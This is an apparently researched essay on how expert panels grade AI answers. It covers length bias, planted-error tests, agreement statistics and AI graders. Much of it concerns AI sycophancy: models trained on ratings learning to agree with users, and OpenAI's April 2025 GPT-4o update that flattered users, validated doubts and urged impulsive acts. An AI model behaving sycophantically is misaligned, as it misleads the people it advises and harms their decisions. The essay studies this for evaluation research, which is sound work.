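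OpenAI sensibly varied the verbosity of the same models. If it had compared long replies with short ones, and its better models also wrote more, the penalty would have lowered their scores for being better. But the method still assumes that each extra 500 characters adds the same number of points whatever the model, the question or the length of the reply. This can't be true at the extremes, since an empty reply would receive a bonus of 12 points on HealthBench. Models from other companies may also gain more or less from extra length than OpenAI's do.

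The adjustment also treats the average gain from writing more as undeserved, although some of it may come from useful information. If half of the gain on HealthBench is deserved, the penalty should be half as large, and GPT-5.1 would be roughly level with GPT-5.5 in third place.

There is still a good case for some penalty on length, because longer replies take more time to read and contain more claims that could be wrong. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Its individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its replies contained an error only 3% less often, because each reply made more claims.

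### What the remedies remove

The simplest remedy is to ask for answers of the same length. This works well for office-hours questions, where a student wants a short reply anyway. But for a legal memo, a 1,000-word requirement might force the better author to cut an exception that matters to the client, while the weaker author pads. The panel would then be grading how well each author writes to a fixed length, which may differ from how well they write for clients.

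Researchers can instead leave the answers unchanged and adjust for length statistically. This also removes any differences in quality that go with length, as it may on HealthBench. The adjustment also needs enough cases in which the better answer is shorter. In JudgmentBench, the higher-level document was shorter in only about eleven of the 1,530 comparisons, so no statistical adjustment could have replaced the rewriting experiment.

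Polish and tone are harder to measure than length. Researchers could remove them by having an AI model rewrite every answer in one plain style, which would also help hide who wrote each answer. But a doctor's choice between "this is" and "this could be" an allergic reaction is part of the advice, and a rewrite that makes every answer sound equally sure would erase it. The rewriting model might also correct a wrong dose without anyone noticing, so an expert would have to spend time comparing the claims before and after. In a reply to a frightened patient, tone may matter as much as the facts, and it shouldn't be removed.

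Researchers can test whether polish hides mistakes from graders by planting errors in some answers and leaving the others unchanged. They could take sound replies to patients and add one serious mistake to each, such as a drug that interacts with one the patient already takes. They would then write a plain and a polished version of each reply and randomly choose which version each physician sees. If physicians catch 60% of the mistakes in plain replies but only 40% in polished ones, polish is making mistakes harder to catch, even if the physicians agree closely with each other. With 40 gradings of each version, a difference of that size could still be luck, because the standard error is about 11 percentage points. With 100 of each, the standard error is about 7 points and the difference is unlikely to be luck.

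Planting errors tests validity directly because the researchers know where the mistakes are. But it covers only the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant, and physicians who expect planted errors may read more suspiciously than usual. It is also a poor basis for choosing graders. A physician who overlooks a wrong dose may be the best on the panel at judging whether a treatment plan suits an elderly patient who lives alone, and dropping everyone who misses planted errors would lose that judgment.

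## The pull toward agreeable answers

An answer's length and polish can sway a grader, and so can its recommendation, especially when it is what the person asking hoped to hear. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she feels well and plans to stop taking her blood pressure tablets. One reply supports her plan. A better one explains that high blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, so feeling well doesn't mean she can stop.

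A physician might grade the first reply too highly for several unrelated reasons. Supporting a patient's decision can seem kind. The physician may believe doctors prescribe these tablets too freely, and so agree with the reply. If the rubric asks whether the reply "addresses the patient's concern", the physician may tick yes out of habit. Or the physician may have seen that a colleague gave the reply a 5.

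These distort a panel's results in different ways, although people tend to call them all agreement bias. Physicians who all like supportive replies will agree with one another more, while physicians with opposite views on blood pressure tablets will agree less.

### Siding with the person who asked

Developers train AI models to produce answers that people rate highly, so if raters prefer agreeable answers, the models can become sycophantic. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this preference in 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies. The researchers used an AI model to identify how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, then used those differences to predict the workers' choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best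 predictors, and truthful replies also did better, but no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

Agreeing with a user is not a fault if the user is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had an AI grader judge whether each user's claim was valid, as well as how far each reply agreed with it. They examined HH-RLHF and two other datasets:

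| Dataset | Who chose | Chosen reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, as if they had asked | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users, about their own questions | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was harmless. When users made valid factual claims, agreeable replies were right to agree, and they led by about 14 percentage points in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

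The results for invalid claims about morals and relationships were less consistent. Agreeable replies led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, but trailed by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. The Chatbot Arena result is worrying because those users were judging replies to their own questions and favoured agreement even more when they were wrong. But the datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions, so the different results may not be due to who was judging.

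In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether agreement raises ratings. They had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either took their side or told them they were wrong. Another 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dilemma from an online forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, then read a single reply that was either sycophantic or not. Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality than the others. Those who received sycophantic replies also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

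A 9% difference is modest. In the live conversations it amounted to 0.46 points on a seven-point scale, and the confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 for the ratings. A randomly chosen rating of the sycophantic chatbot would then be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the other chatbot about 59% of the time.

The live experiment also gave participants good reason to dislike the critical chatbot. According to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers instructed it to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". It did so even when the user had behaved well, so some of its advice was bad. The forum dilemmas are a fairer test because the critical reply matched the forum's verdict, and participants still rated it lower. Neither experiment included a neutral reply, so we can't tell how much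 of the difference comes from people rewarding agreement and how much from them punishing criticism.

Two later studies suggest that punishment for disagreement is the larger part. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of one AI model. One was told to put accuracy first, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the fourth received no special instructions. They first measured how often each version still answered factual questions correctly after a user had repeatedly argued for a different answer. Then 200 people each used one version to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard.

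| Version | Right answers under pressure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% |

Participants rated the accurate version significantly lower than all the others on respect and satisfaction. On five-point scales, it scored about 0.8 points below the ordinary version on respect and 0.6 below it on satisfaction. But the sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one.

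This doesn't mean that participants preferred wrong answers, because they were discussing matters of opinion, while the accuracy figures came from separate factual tests. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that the instructions changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to agree, so participants may have disliked how it disagreed.

People can like a chatbot less when it is more sycophantic. In Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 people made decisions about things like investments and charitable giving, some of them after talking to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning, and a more sycophantic version was 59 points more likely. Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may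 already flatter people about as much as people like.

A panel is therefore most likely to go wrong when it compares an ordinary, fairly agreeable model with one that is more willing to contradict people. Comparisons between AI and human advisers carry the same risk. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people talked with an AI model or another person about how much of a possible £97 prize to give to charity. Among the AI advisers, 87% affirmed the person's plan, compared with 47% of the human advisers.

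People rated the AI's advice much higher, and they found both kinds of adviser less manipulative when they seemed more sycophantic. The AI also wrote about eight times as many words and gave more facts, so agreement may explain only a little of its lead. An adviser who agrees with someone's plan isn't trying to change it, which may be all that people meant by "less manipulative".

Many professional questions don't create this pull because the person asking has no preferred answer, as when a law student asks what "consideration" means. But a client may hope to hear that a deal is legal, and a patient may want antibiotics for a cold.

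### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company relied on users' approval when it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, in late April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday.

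The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good before the release, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each new model, said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly call the problem sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had no pre-release test that tracked sycophancy, so it had to weigh a vague warning against favourable results. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

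The testers may have noticed the problem because they had long conversations with the model. A single supportive reply can look reasonable, so a panel that grades one reply at a time might accept every one. Someone who talks to the model for hours is more likely to notice that it supports every plan.

The episode is still only weak evidence that experts can detect sycophancy, because OpenAI does not say how often its testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine. If they feel uneasy about half of all updates, they would be right about some of the bad ones by chance. A specific test would have been more useful than vague unease, and OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to block releases over concerns about behaviour even when users' ratings are good.

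### Whether an outsider is safer

Expert graders usually read conversations between an AI model and someone else, so they aren't the ones being flattered. A lawyer grading a legal memo has no reason to be disappointed that a stranger's case is weak, so the lawyer ought to be a better judge of the memo than the client is.

Experiments with members of the public partly support this. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), people read conversations in which a chatbot either agreed with and flattered the user or tended to challenge them. They rated the chatbot on three components of sycophancy and on the quality of its information. The table shows the correlation between each component and information quality in two samples of about 290 readers.

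| Component | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | −0.08 | 0.00 |
| Obsequiousness, such as excessive flattery | −0.27 | −0.33 |
| Excitement about the conversation | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The readers seem to have disliked obvious flattery, but uncritical agreement made no detectable difference to how they rated the information. Outside readers are safer graders than users who enjoy being told they are right. But a good grader should mark down unwarranted agreement, and these readers apparently did not. The conversations were about personal and moral questions, so it is hard to say how often the agreement was unwarranted. The correlations may also include a halo effect, because readers who liked a chatbot overall may have described it as both enthusiastic and informative.

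Outsiders can also choose a sycophantic answer because they don't know that it is wrong. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. Crowdworkers then compared a reply that corrected the user with one that agreed. The researchers had selected the agreeing reply from 4,096 attempts for its persuasiveness. The crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise. Professionals should make fewer such mistakes within their own field.

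A study can lose the benefit of outside graders by asking them to imagine that they are the person seeking advice. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study did this with forum dilemmas, and they favoured sycophantic replies at least as strongly as participants who discussed their own conflicts. The professors who graded answers about contracts were told to choose the answer they would rather give a student, which is a better instruction. Clinicians could similarly be asked to choose the reply they would want a colleague to send a patient.

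Even a knowledgeable outsider knows only what the user has said. If a man describes an argument with his sister, the grader reads only his account, and a reply that takes his side may look fair. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Graders could use a rubric to check whether a reply mentions it. This would probably work better than judging whether a reply is too supportive, since the experts in *What Users Cannot See* had trouble agreeing even on how much a reply endorsed the user's view.

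The people in these experiments were crowdworkers, chatbot users or other members of the public. Few studies have tested this on professionals who grade AI advice. A physician with no stake in a conversation is probably less drawn to flattery than the patient is, but may still be drawn to it somewhat.

### How a shared pull can raise agreement and lower accuracy

An invented example shows why a pull toward agreeable answers is hard to detect. Graders compare pairs of replies, one agreeable and one blunt. The agreeable reply is better in half the pairs and the blunt reply in the other half. Without any pull, each grader independently picks the better reply 75% of the time. Two graders then agree on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of pairs, and the majority of three graders is right 84% of the time.

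Now suppose every grader is drawn to agreeable replies. Each picks the better reply 90% of the time when that reply is the agreeable one, but only 60% of the time when it is the blunt one. Their average accuracy is still 75%. Two graders agree on 82% of the first kind of pair and 52% of the second, so overall agreement rises to 67%. The three-person majority is right on 97% of the first kind and 65% of the second, so its overall accuracy falls to 81%.

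The same thing happens for other values. If $p$ is a grader's average accuracy and $t$ is the size of the pull (0.15 here), agreement between two graders is

$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2 + 2t^2$$

and the accuracy of a three-person majority is

$$M = 3p^2 - 2p^3 - (6p-3)\,t^2$$

A stronger pull always increases agreement among graders, but it makes the majority less accurate as long as graders are right more than half the time on average. The pull helps the panel on pairs it would mostly have got right anyway and hurts it on pairs where it had less margin for error.

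Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, doesn't reveal the problem. The graders now choose the agreeable reply 65% of the time instead of 50%, which raises chance agreement from 50% to 54.5%, but kappa still rises slightly, from 0.25 to 0.27.

Larger panels help less than they should, and sometimes they make things worse:

| Graders | No pull, all pairs | With the pull, all pairs | Blunt reply better, each grader right 60% | Blunt reply better, each grader right 40% |
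|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 84% | 81% | 65% | 35% |
| 9 | 95% | 87% | 73% | 27% |
| 25 | 99.7% | 92% | 85% | 15% |

In the last column, most graders choose the wrong reply, so adding graders makes the majority wrong more often.

The pull in this example is stronger than the average in the preference datasets, where people chose the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time when the replies differed, compared with 65% here. If agreeable and blunt replies were equally often the better ones, 59% would correspond to a pull of 0.09, which would reduce a three-person majority's accuracy by only about one percentage point. But the pull can be stronger than average on particular questions, as the Chatbot Arena results for invalid moral claims suggest. Researchers should therefore report accuracy separately for cases in which the right advice is unwelcome, because overall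 accuracy could be 75% with or without the pull.

### Answers that match the grader's own view

Several experiments show that expert graders' own opinions also affect their judgment. In *Publication Prejudices* (1977), the psychologist Michael Mahoney asked 75 journal reviewers to assess manuscripts that described identical methods but reported different results. Reviewers were much harsher when the results contradicted their theoretical views. They also agreed poorly with one another.

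Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) found that psychologists trusted an AI system's recommendations more, and accepted them more often, when the recommendations matched their own judgment. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, and they aligned more with the AI's advice when it mirrored their own mistaken judgment. Some of this alignment would be expected even if the pathologists ignored the advice, since anyone who keeps a first estimate will end up close to advice that repeats it. The danger is that the AI's agreement makes the expert feel sure of an answer that nobody has really checked.

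People without medical training do something similar. Dolan (2026), in *People trust human nurses more than AI*, describes a study in which people judged health advice partly by whether it matched their intuitions. This match often mattered more than whether the advice came from a nurse or an AI model.

Graders who prefer answers they agree with are not always biased, though. Suppose a physician and an AI model each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they agree, they are both right 94% of the time (0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04)). When they disagree, the AI is right only half the time. A physician who can't look up the answer should therefore give higher accuracy grades to replies that match their own view.

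That reasoning fails if the physician and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, for example because both learned an outdated guideline. Their agreement is then much weaker evidence that they are right. The reasoning also doesn't justify letting the conclusion affect grades for other qualities, as Mahoney's reviewers did when they judged identical methods differently. A lawyer who thinks a memo reaches the wrong conclusion can mark it down for that, but should still give it credit for citing the relevant cases.

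Loyalty can influence experts even when they start with no opinion. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from case files. The researchers led some experts to believe they were working for the prosecution and others to believe they were working for the defence. The prosecution group tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous than the defence group did.

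None of these experiments had professionals grade AI advice on a panel, and such evidence is scarce. They do suggest that when a panel is divided about a treatment, graders' own views will add to their disagreement, and some of the apparent noise will be predictable from what each grader believes. If everyone on the panel favours the treatment, their views would instead raise agreement. The forensic experiment also gives reason for caution when a company pays experts to grade its own product, particularly if they can tell which answers came from that product.

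### Ticking "yes" and following colleagues

Some graders tend to mark a criterion as met unless something is obviously wrong. If two graders ticked "yes" 95% of the time without reading the answers, AC1 would be about 0.90, but kappa would be about 0, which would show that they agreed only by chance. But if both graders favor agreeable answers, kappa rises too, so it doesn't reveal the bias.

A high pass rate doesn't prove that graders accept answers out of habit. The HealthBench physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, but most of the replies may have met them. To detect habitual acceptance, researchers need to include answers they know are wrong. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI system had taken from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions, and could either accept each figure or flag it as incorrect. This kind of design can distinguish careful checkers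 from people who accept everything, because the latter will also accept the wrong figures. But checking a number against a table is much simpler than judging advice, so expert panels may make such errors at a different rate.

Rubrics sometimes encourage graders to agree by making "yes" the easier answer. If graders must explain every "no" but not every "yes", a tired physician can save time by ticking "yes". Asking for a short quotation from the reply to support each "yes" would make the two answers closer in effort.

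Another remedy is to reverse the wording of some criteria. A grader who says yes both to "warns about the risk of stopping the tablets" and to "leaves out the risk of stopping the tablets" has not read one of them properly. Rehani and colleagues included reversed items in their scale, such as whether the chatbot questioned the user's assumptions. But people misread negatives, and researchers may then mistake confusion for carelessness. A few reversed criteria are enough for a check. Pairwise comparisons avoid the tendency to say yes, since they have no "yes" to tick.

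Conformity among graders is easier to prevent, but it can make reliability look much better than it is. Suppose the quality of answers and each grader's error both have a variance of 1. If two graders work independently, their scores have a correlation of 0.50. If the second grader sees the first one's score and reports the average of that score and their own, the correlation rises to 0.87.

The two graders' average score also becomes less accurate. Its typical error rises from 0.71 to 0.79, because the first grader's opinion now counts for three-quarters of the average. Averaging already takes both graders' judgments into account without favoring whoever scored first, so the second grader doesn't need to move toward a colleague's score, even if doing so feels reasonable.

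### Comparing the remedies

Researchers can measure the pull toward the asker's side by reversing the asker's stance. For example, a patient wants to keep taking a drug in one version of a question and to stop taking it in the other. Different graders see each version, with the same two replies. If 90% choose the better reply when it supports what the patient wants and 60% choose it when it doesn't, the pull is half the difference, or 15 percentage points.

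Pooling the two versions also cancels much of the error. Suppose that graders choose the better reply 90% of the time when it is agreeable and 40% of the time when it is blunt. If 20 graders all see the better reply in its blunt form, and a coin toss settles ties, the majority will be right only 19% of the time. If ten graders see each version, the majority will be right about 95% of the time, because half of the graders are now pulled toward the better reply.

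This works only if the same reply is better in both versions. That holds for questions like whether a drug is safe, but not for every choice. A patient's wishes are a good reason to recommend one of two equally effective treatments, and a reply that ignored them would deserve a lower grade. The replies also need wording that fits both versions, since one that begins "you're right to be worried" won't make sense to a patient who isn't.

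A related test reverses the stance before the AI model answers, to see whether its advice changes. Naveed and Fain used 1,591 pairs of descriptions of the same conflict, told from opposite sides. The model without special instructions told both people they were not in the wrong in about 25% of the pairs, and the strongly sycophantic version did so in 63%. A grader who reads only one side's conversation would have trouble noticing this. The test could replace some expert grading, because no one has to decide who is right to see that the two answers can't both be correct.

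Reversing the asker's stance doesn't control for graders' own opinions. Researchers can record these opinions beforehand, just as they can record graders' views on what chatbots should do. If physicians who generally prefer surgery give a reply recommending it an average of 4.2 and the others give it 3.4, the graders' views account for the 0.8-point gap. The gap doesn't show which group, if either, is biased.

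Asking graders for their opinions immediately before they grade could strengthen their preference for replies that agree with them, because people who have just committed to a view may defend it. Asking some weeks earlier, in a questionnaire that mixes the relevant questions with others, should reduce that risk. For factual questions, graders could instead look up the evidence before they read the reply.

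Once researchers know the graders' views, they can pair people who disagree. If one grader's opinion adds half a point to a reply's score and the other's subtracts half a point, the two effects cancel in the average. Pairing graders this way will probably lower the panel's reliability coefficient, even when it makes the average fairer.

Pairing makes sense where informed professionals really are divided. Balancing every physician who accepts the evidence for a vaccine with one who rejects it would be a mistake, because a fringe view would then make up half of the mean. Pairing also can't remove a pull that both graders share. For example, two surgeons who disagree about an operation may both prefer a reply that supports the patient.

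Graders on every panel should score independently before any discussion, which prevents conformity and takes almost no extra effort. It doesn't help with the other pulls, because graders can share a preference without talking to each other. Discussion afterwards can still be valuable. If only one physician noticed that a patient takes lithium, the others should change their grades once they hear about it.

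Researchers can keep both sets of scores, using the independent ones to measure reliability and the revised ones to judge the answers. They should also ask graders to explain each change, since a grader should lower a grade after realizing "I missed the lithium" but not because "everyone else gave it a 2."

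## Specialists, general raters and AI models as graders

If no one on a panel knows that ibuprofen interacts with lithium, the panel won't notice the error when a reply recommends ibuprofen to a man on lithium, even if its members score independently. A clinical pharmacologist would know, but specialists are scarce and expensive, so many studies rely on general physicians, members of the public or AI models. How much this weakens the grading depends on which quality they are grading.

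### Experts and crowdworkers on empathy

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared the grades that three experts, online crowdworkers and AI models gave to the same 200 text conversations. In each conversation, one person described a personal problem and another tried to support them. The 21 grading questions came from four rating schemes, each with its own set of conversations. *Nature Machine Intelligence* has since published the study, according to Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026).

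The crowd's average score was higher than the experts' on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, the supporter answered that everyone wishes things were different. The experts thought this dismissed the person's feelings because it treated a personal problem as something everybody goes through. One of four crowdworkers agreed. The other three thought it validated the person's emotions, encouraged them to say more or showed understanding.

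Leniency alone would be easy to correct, but the crowdworkers also seem to have misread some replies. In 48% of the conversations that the experts judged dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the supporter had validated the person's emotions or shown understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way. Brief training doesn't seem to fix the problem, since the workers on one of the four schemes had an hour of it and still matched the experts poorly on two of the scheme's three questions.

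| Graders compared | Median weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| One expert and another | 0.58 |
| The experts' median score and an AI model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.60 |
| The experts' median score and the crowd | 0.33 |

The table compares the AI model with the median of three experts' scores, but compares each expert with another individual expert. The median contains less random error than one expert's score, so it is easier to match. This may explain why the AI model appears to agree with the experts slightly better than they agree with one another. If these kappas behave like correlations, the Spearman–Brown formula implies that the AI model's agreement with a single expert would be about 0.51, a little below the 0.58 between experts.

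The median also hides the AI model's poor agreement with the experts on whether the supporter dismissed the person's emotions. The model's kappa with the experts was only 0.17 on this question, while pairs of experts reached 0.35 to 0.51. A company screening a support chatbot for harm would care about this question more than most of the others.

Experts may be the wrong graders for some purposes. One of the four schemes asked how understood or cared for a reply would make its recipient feel, and the recipients had answered similar questions themselves. On six of nine such questions, the crowd's scores matched the recipients' better than the experts' did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues warn that the crowd and the recipients may both have scored generously, which would bring their scores closer without any shared insight. Even so, people in distress know better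 than experts in the technique of supportive conversation whether a reply helped them feel understood.

### A beginner, a resident and a specialist

Krichevsky and colleagues chose their three graders to differ in experience: a resident with one year of practice, a resident with four years, and a specialist in clinical pharmacology with 23 years. All three graded the same 70 pairs of physician and ChatGPT answers about drugs.

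| | One year | Four years | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred the physicians' answer | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% |
| Median quality of information, physicians and ChatGPT | 5 and 2 | 5 and 2 | 5 and 2 |
| Physicians' answers with a factual error | 5.7% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| ChatGPT's answers with a factual error | 45.7% | 32.9% | 55.7% |
| Median quality of language, physicians and ChatGPT | 5 and 4 | 5 and 5 | 4 and 3 |

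The beginner's grades would have been enough if the hospital had only wanted to know which source was better. The gap in quality was large, and all three graders may also have leaned the same way because they recognised the chatbot.

The beginner's and the specialist's error counts differed much more, with an alpha of 0.486. The beginner counted eight times as many errors in ChatGPT's answers as in the physicians', while the specialist counted just over three times as many. The specialist judged ChatGPT more harshly than the beginner did, but also found three times as many errors in the physicians' answers as the beginner had. A hospital deciding whether its own advice service needs a second check would learn more from the specialist's count.

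Krichevsky and colleagues say that the number of errors each grader counted reflected the grader's expertise. The specialist's count fits that explanation, but the resident with four years' experience found fewer errors in ChatGPT's answers than the beginner did. With only one grader at each level, nobody can separate the effect of experience from that of personal habits. The graders also sometimes counted an omission as an error, so the specialist may have noticed more mistakes or used a broader definition of one. An independent list of the errors in each answer would settle which explanation is right.

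### What lay readers notice

Members of the public are the cheapest graders, and they are the people who will follow the advice. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, later published in *NEJM AI*, reports three experiments with a total of about 300 online participants. The medical answers came from doctors on a health forum or from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Four physicians had already classified the AI answers as accurate or inaccurate.

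In the second experiment, 96 readers rated ten answers each without knowing who wrote them:

| | Doctors | AI, inaccurate | AI, accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness, from 1 to 5 | 3.85 | 4.06 | 4.26 |
| Judged valid | 81% | 87% | 95% |
| Willingness to follow the advice, from 1 to 5 | 3.68 | 3.85 | 4.00 |

Readers trusted inaccurate AI answers about as much as doctors' answers. That comparison may be unfair to the readers, because the doctors' answers weren't a gold standard. Hedrih (2025) points out in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* that doctors on such forums are usually volunteers and may not give their most thorough answer. Six other physicians who graded the answers without knowing the source also found no significant difference in accuracy between the doctors' answers and the AI's.

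The gap between accurate and inaccurate AI answers is a better test of the readers, and it was only 0.2 points for trust. If the ratings were normally distributed, a random accurate answer would get a higher rating than a random inaccurate one about 56% of the time. But the physicians rated accuracy as "yes", "maybe" or "no", and an answer with three maybes and a yes counted as inaccurate, so some of the answers that readers trusted may have been only slightly flawed.

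Lay ratings are useful for finding out whether patients understand an answer and would follow it, but they are a poor measure of whether patients should follow it.

### When seniority and specialty change little

Several studies of professionals found that more expertise made little difference to grading or seemed to make it worse. Borgohain and Mariathas found that medical specialty explained little of the disagreement in HealthBench, and Salinas et al. (2026) found no tendency for stronger contracts professors to choose differently. In JudgmentBench, the most senior lawyers recovered the intended order less often than their juniors.

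These results do not contradict the specialist's higher error count. Everyone on those panels was a qualified professional, so their expertise varied little. Much of what they graded, such as clarity or completeness, needs general training more than specialist knowledge. Specialty should matter most when a question falls within the grader's own field, and averaging over all questions makes that advantage look smaller.

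Average accuracy can also hide a large difference between generalists and specialists on a few dangerous answers. Suppose 2% of replies contain a dangerous error that is hard to notice without specialist knowledge. Generalists catch 20% of those errors and specialists catch 80%, while both groups grade 85% of the other replies correctly. Overall, generalists are right 83.7% of the time and specialists 84.9%. A study of a few hundred replies would probably report no difference, even though generalists miss four times as many of the dangerous errors.

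Researchers can use less of specialists' time by having general raters grade everything and specialists check only the facts in their field. This works best with rubrics that score facts separately from other qualities, since specialists are no more qualified than other raters to judge whether a reply is kind.

### The claim that an AI grader matches the experts

AI graders can score thousands of answers in the time a specialist takes to score a few. Developers often justify using them by reporting that the model agrees with experts nearly as much as experts agree with each other. For GDPval, OpenAI trained a grader based on GPT-5 to compare pieces of professional work. Patwardhan and colleagues report that it agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, and that the experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time.

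The five-point gap looks small because much of the agreement in both cases would occur by chance. If chance agreement was between 50% and 60%, the AI grader's agreement beyond chance was only about half to three-quarters of the experts'.

A grader that always chose the human professional's work would have agreed with the experts about 87.5% of the time for GPT-4o, 61% for GPT-5 and at least 52% for Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested. These figures average 67%, slightly above the AI grader's average. The rule would be useless for measuring progress, because it would give every model a win rate of zero.

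Raw agreement is also misleading on HealthBench. Two physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases, but a grader that marked every criterion as met would agree with a physician 77% of the time. OpenAI therefore used macro F1, which gives equal weight to the rarer verdict. That grader would score about 0.44 on this measure, far below the physicians' score of about 0.68. OpenAI found that HealthBench's AI grader matched physicians about as well as they matched one another by macro F1, which is more meaningful than the same result for raw agreement.

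### Why disagreement among experts lowers the bar

Even without lopsided verdicts, an AI grader can pass this test easily if the experts often disagree. Suppose each expert independently sides with the profession's prevailing view with probability $p$, and the AI grader does so with probability $q$. Agreement between two experts, $E$, and between the AI grader and an expert, $G$, is then

$$E = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad G = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

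The two agreement rates are equal when $q = p$, so an AI grader passes if it follows the prevailing view as often as one expert does. A grader that tosses a coin agrees with an expert 50% of the time. That is far below the 82% agreement between experts when $p$ = 0.9, but it nearly passes when $p$ = 0.6, because experts then agree only 52% of the time.

An AI grader can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other just by being more consistent. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), people with graduate degrees compared ten pairs of AI-written research reports. An AI grader matched an individual expert's choice 68% of the time, more often than two experts matched each other, and it matched the majority on eight of the ten pairs. If each expert independently chose the prevailing view 68% of the time, a grader that always chose it would match each expert 68% of the time, while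 two experts would match only 56% of the time. That grader would need no better judgment than the experts have collectively. With only ten pairs, the confidence interval for the AI grader's agreement with an individual expert runs from 54% to 80%, so its advantage is far from certain.

A grader can sometimes score answers more accurately than an expert without reading them. If it gives every answer the panel's average score, its typical squared error is the variance in quality between answers, whereas an expert's is the variance due to severity and random error. The constant score is therefore more accurate whenever the ICC for a single expert is below 0.50. When Jafari's psychiatrists scored chatbot replies, the ICC for a single psychiatrist was below 0.30 on all eight factors, so the constant score would have been closer to the other psychiatrists' scores, on average, than a psychiatrist's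 was.

In *LEXam* (2025), three legal experts scored 50 answers to law exam questions on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers left out one expert at a time and checked whether that expert or a group of AI graders came closer to the mean of the other two experts' scores. The AI group came closer in all three comparisons, and the researchers concluded that it could replace experts in grading open questions.

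But the experts' weighted kappa was only 0.49, and their scores differed by nearly two points on average. Since a quadratically weighted kappa behaves much like an ICC, a grader that gave every answer the average score would have matched the experts about as closely as they matched each other. The AI graders matched them more closely than that, so they were probably responding to the quality of the answers. It is still largely unclear from this result whether they would match a panel whose members agreed more closely.

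A better report would compare the AI grader with simple rules as well as with experts. It would also leave out each expert in turn and measure how well that expert and the AI grader predict the same target, the average of the remaining experts' grades.

### Mistakes that more grading won't remove

Agreement on single verdicts can hide differences in how AI graders and lawyers rank documents, as JudgmentBench shows. In preliminary checks, GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent document to the good one 69 times out of 100, and the good one to the intermediate one 67 times. A lawyer favoured the higher level about as often, 66.9% of the time. But when Yang and colleagues pooled each side's judgments on each task, the mean rank correlation between the lawyers' ranking and GPT-5.4's was only 0.375 for comparisons and 0.200 for rubric scores.

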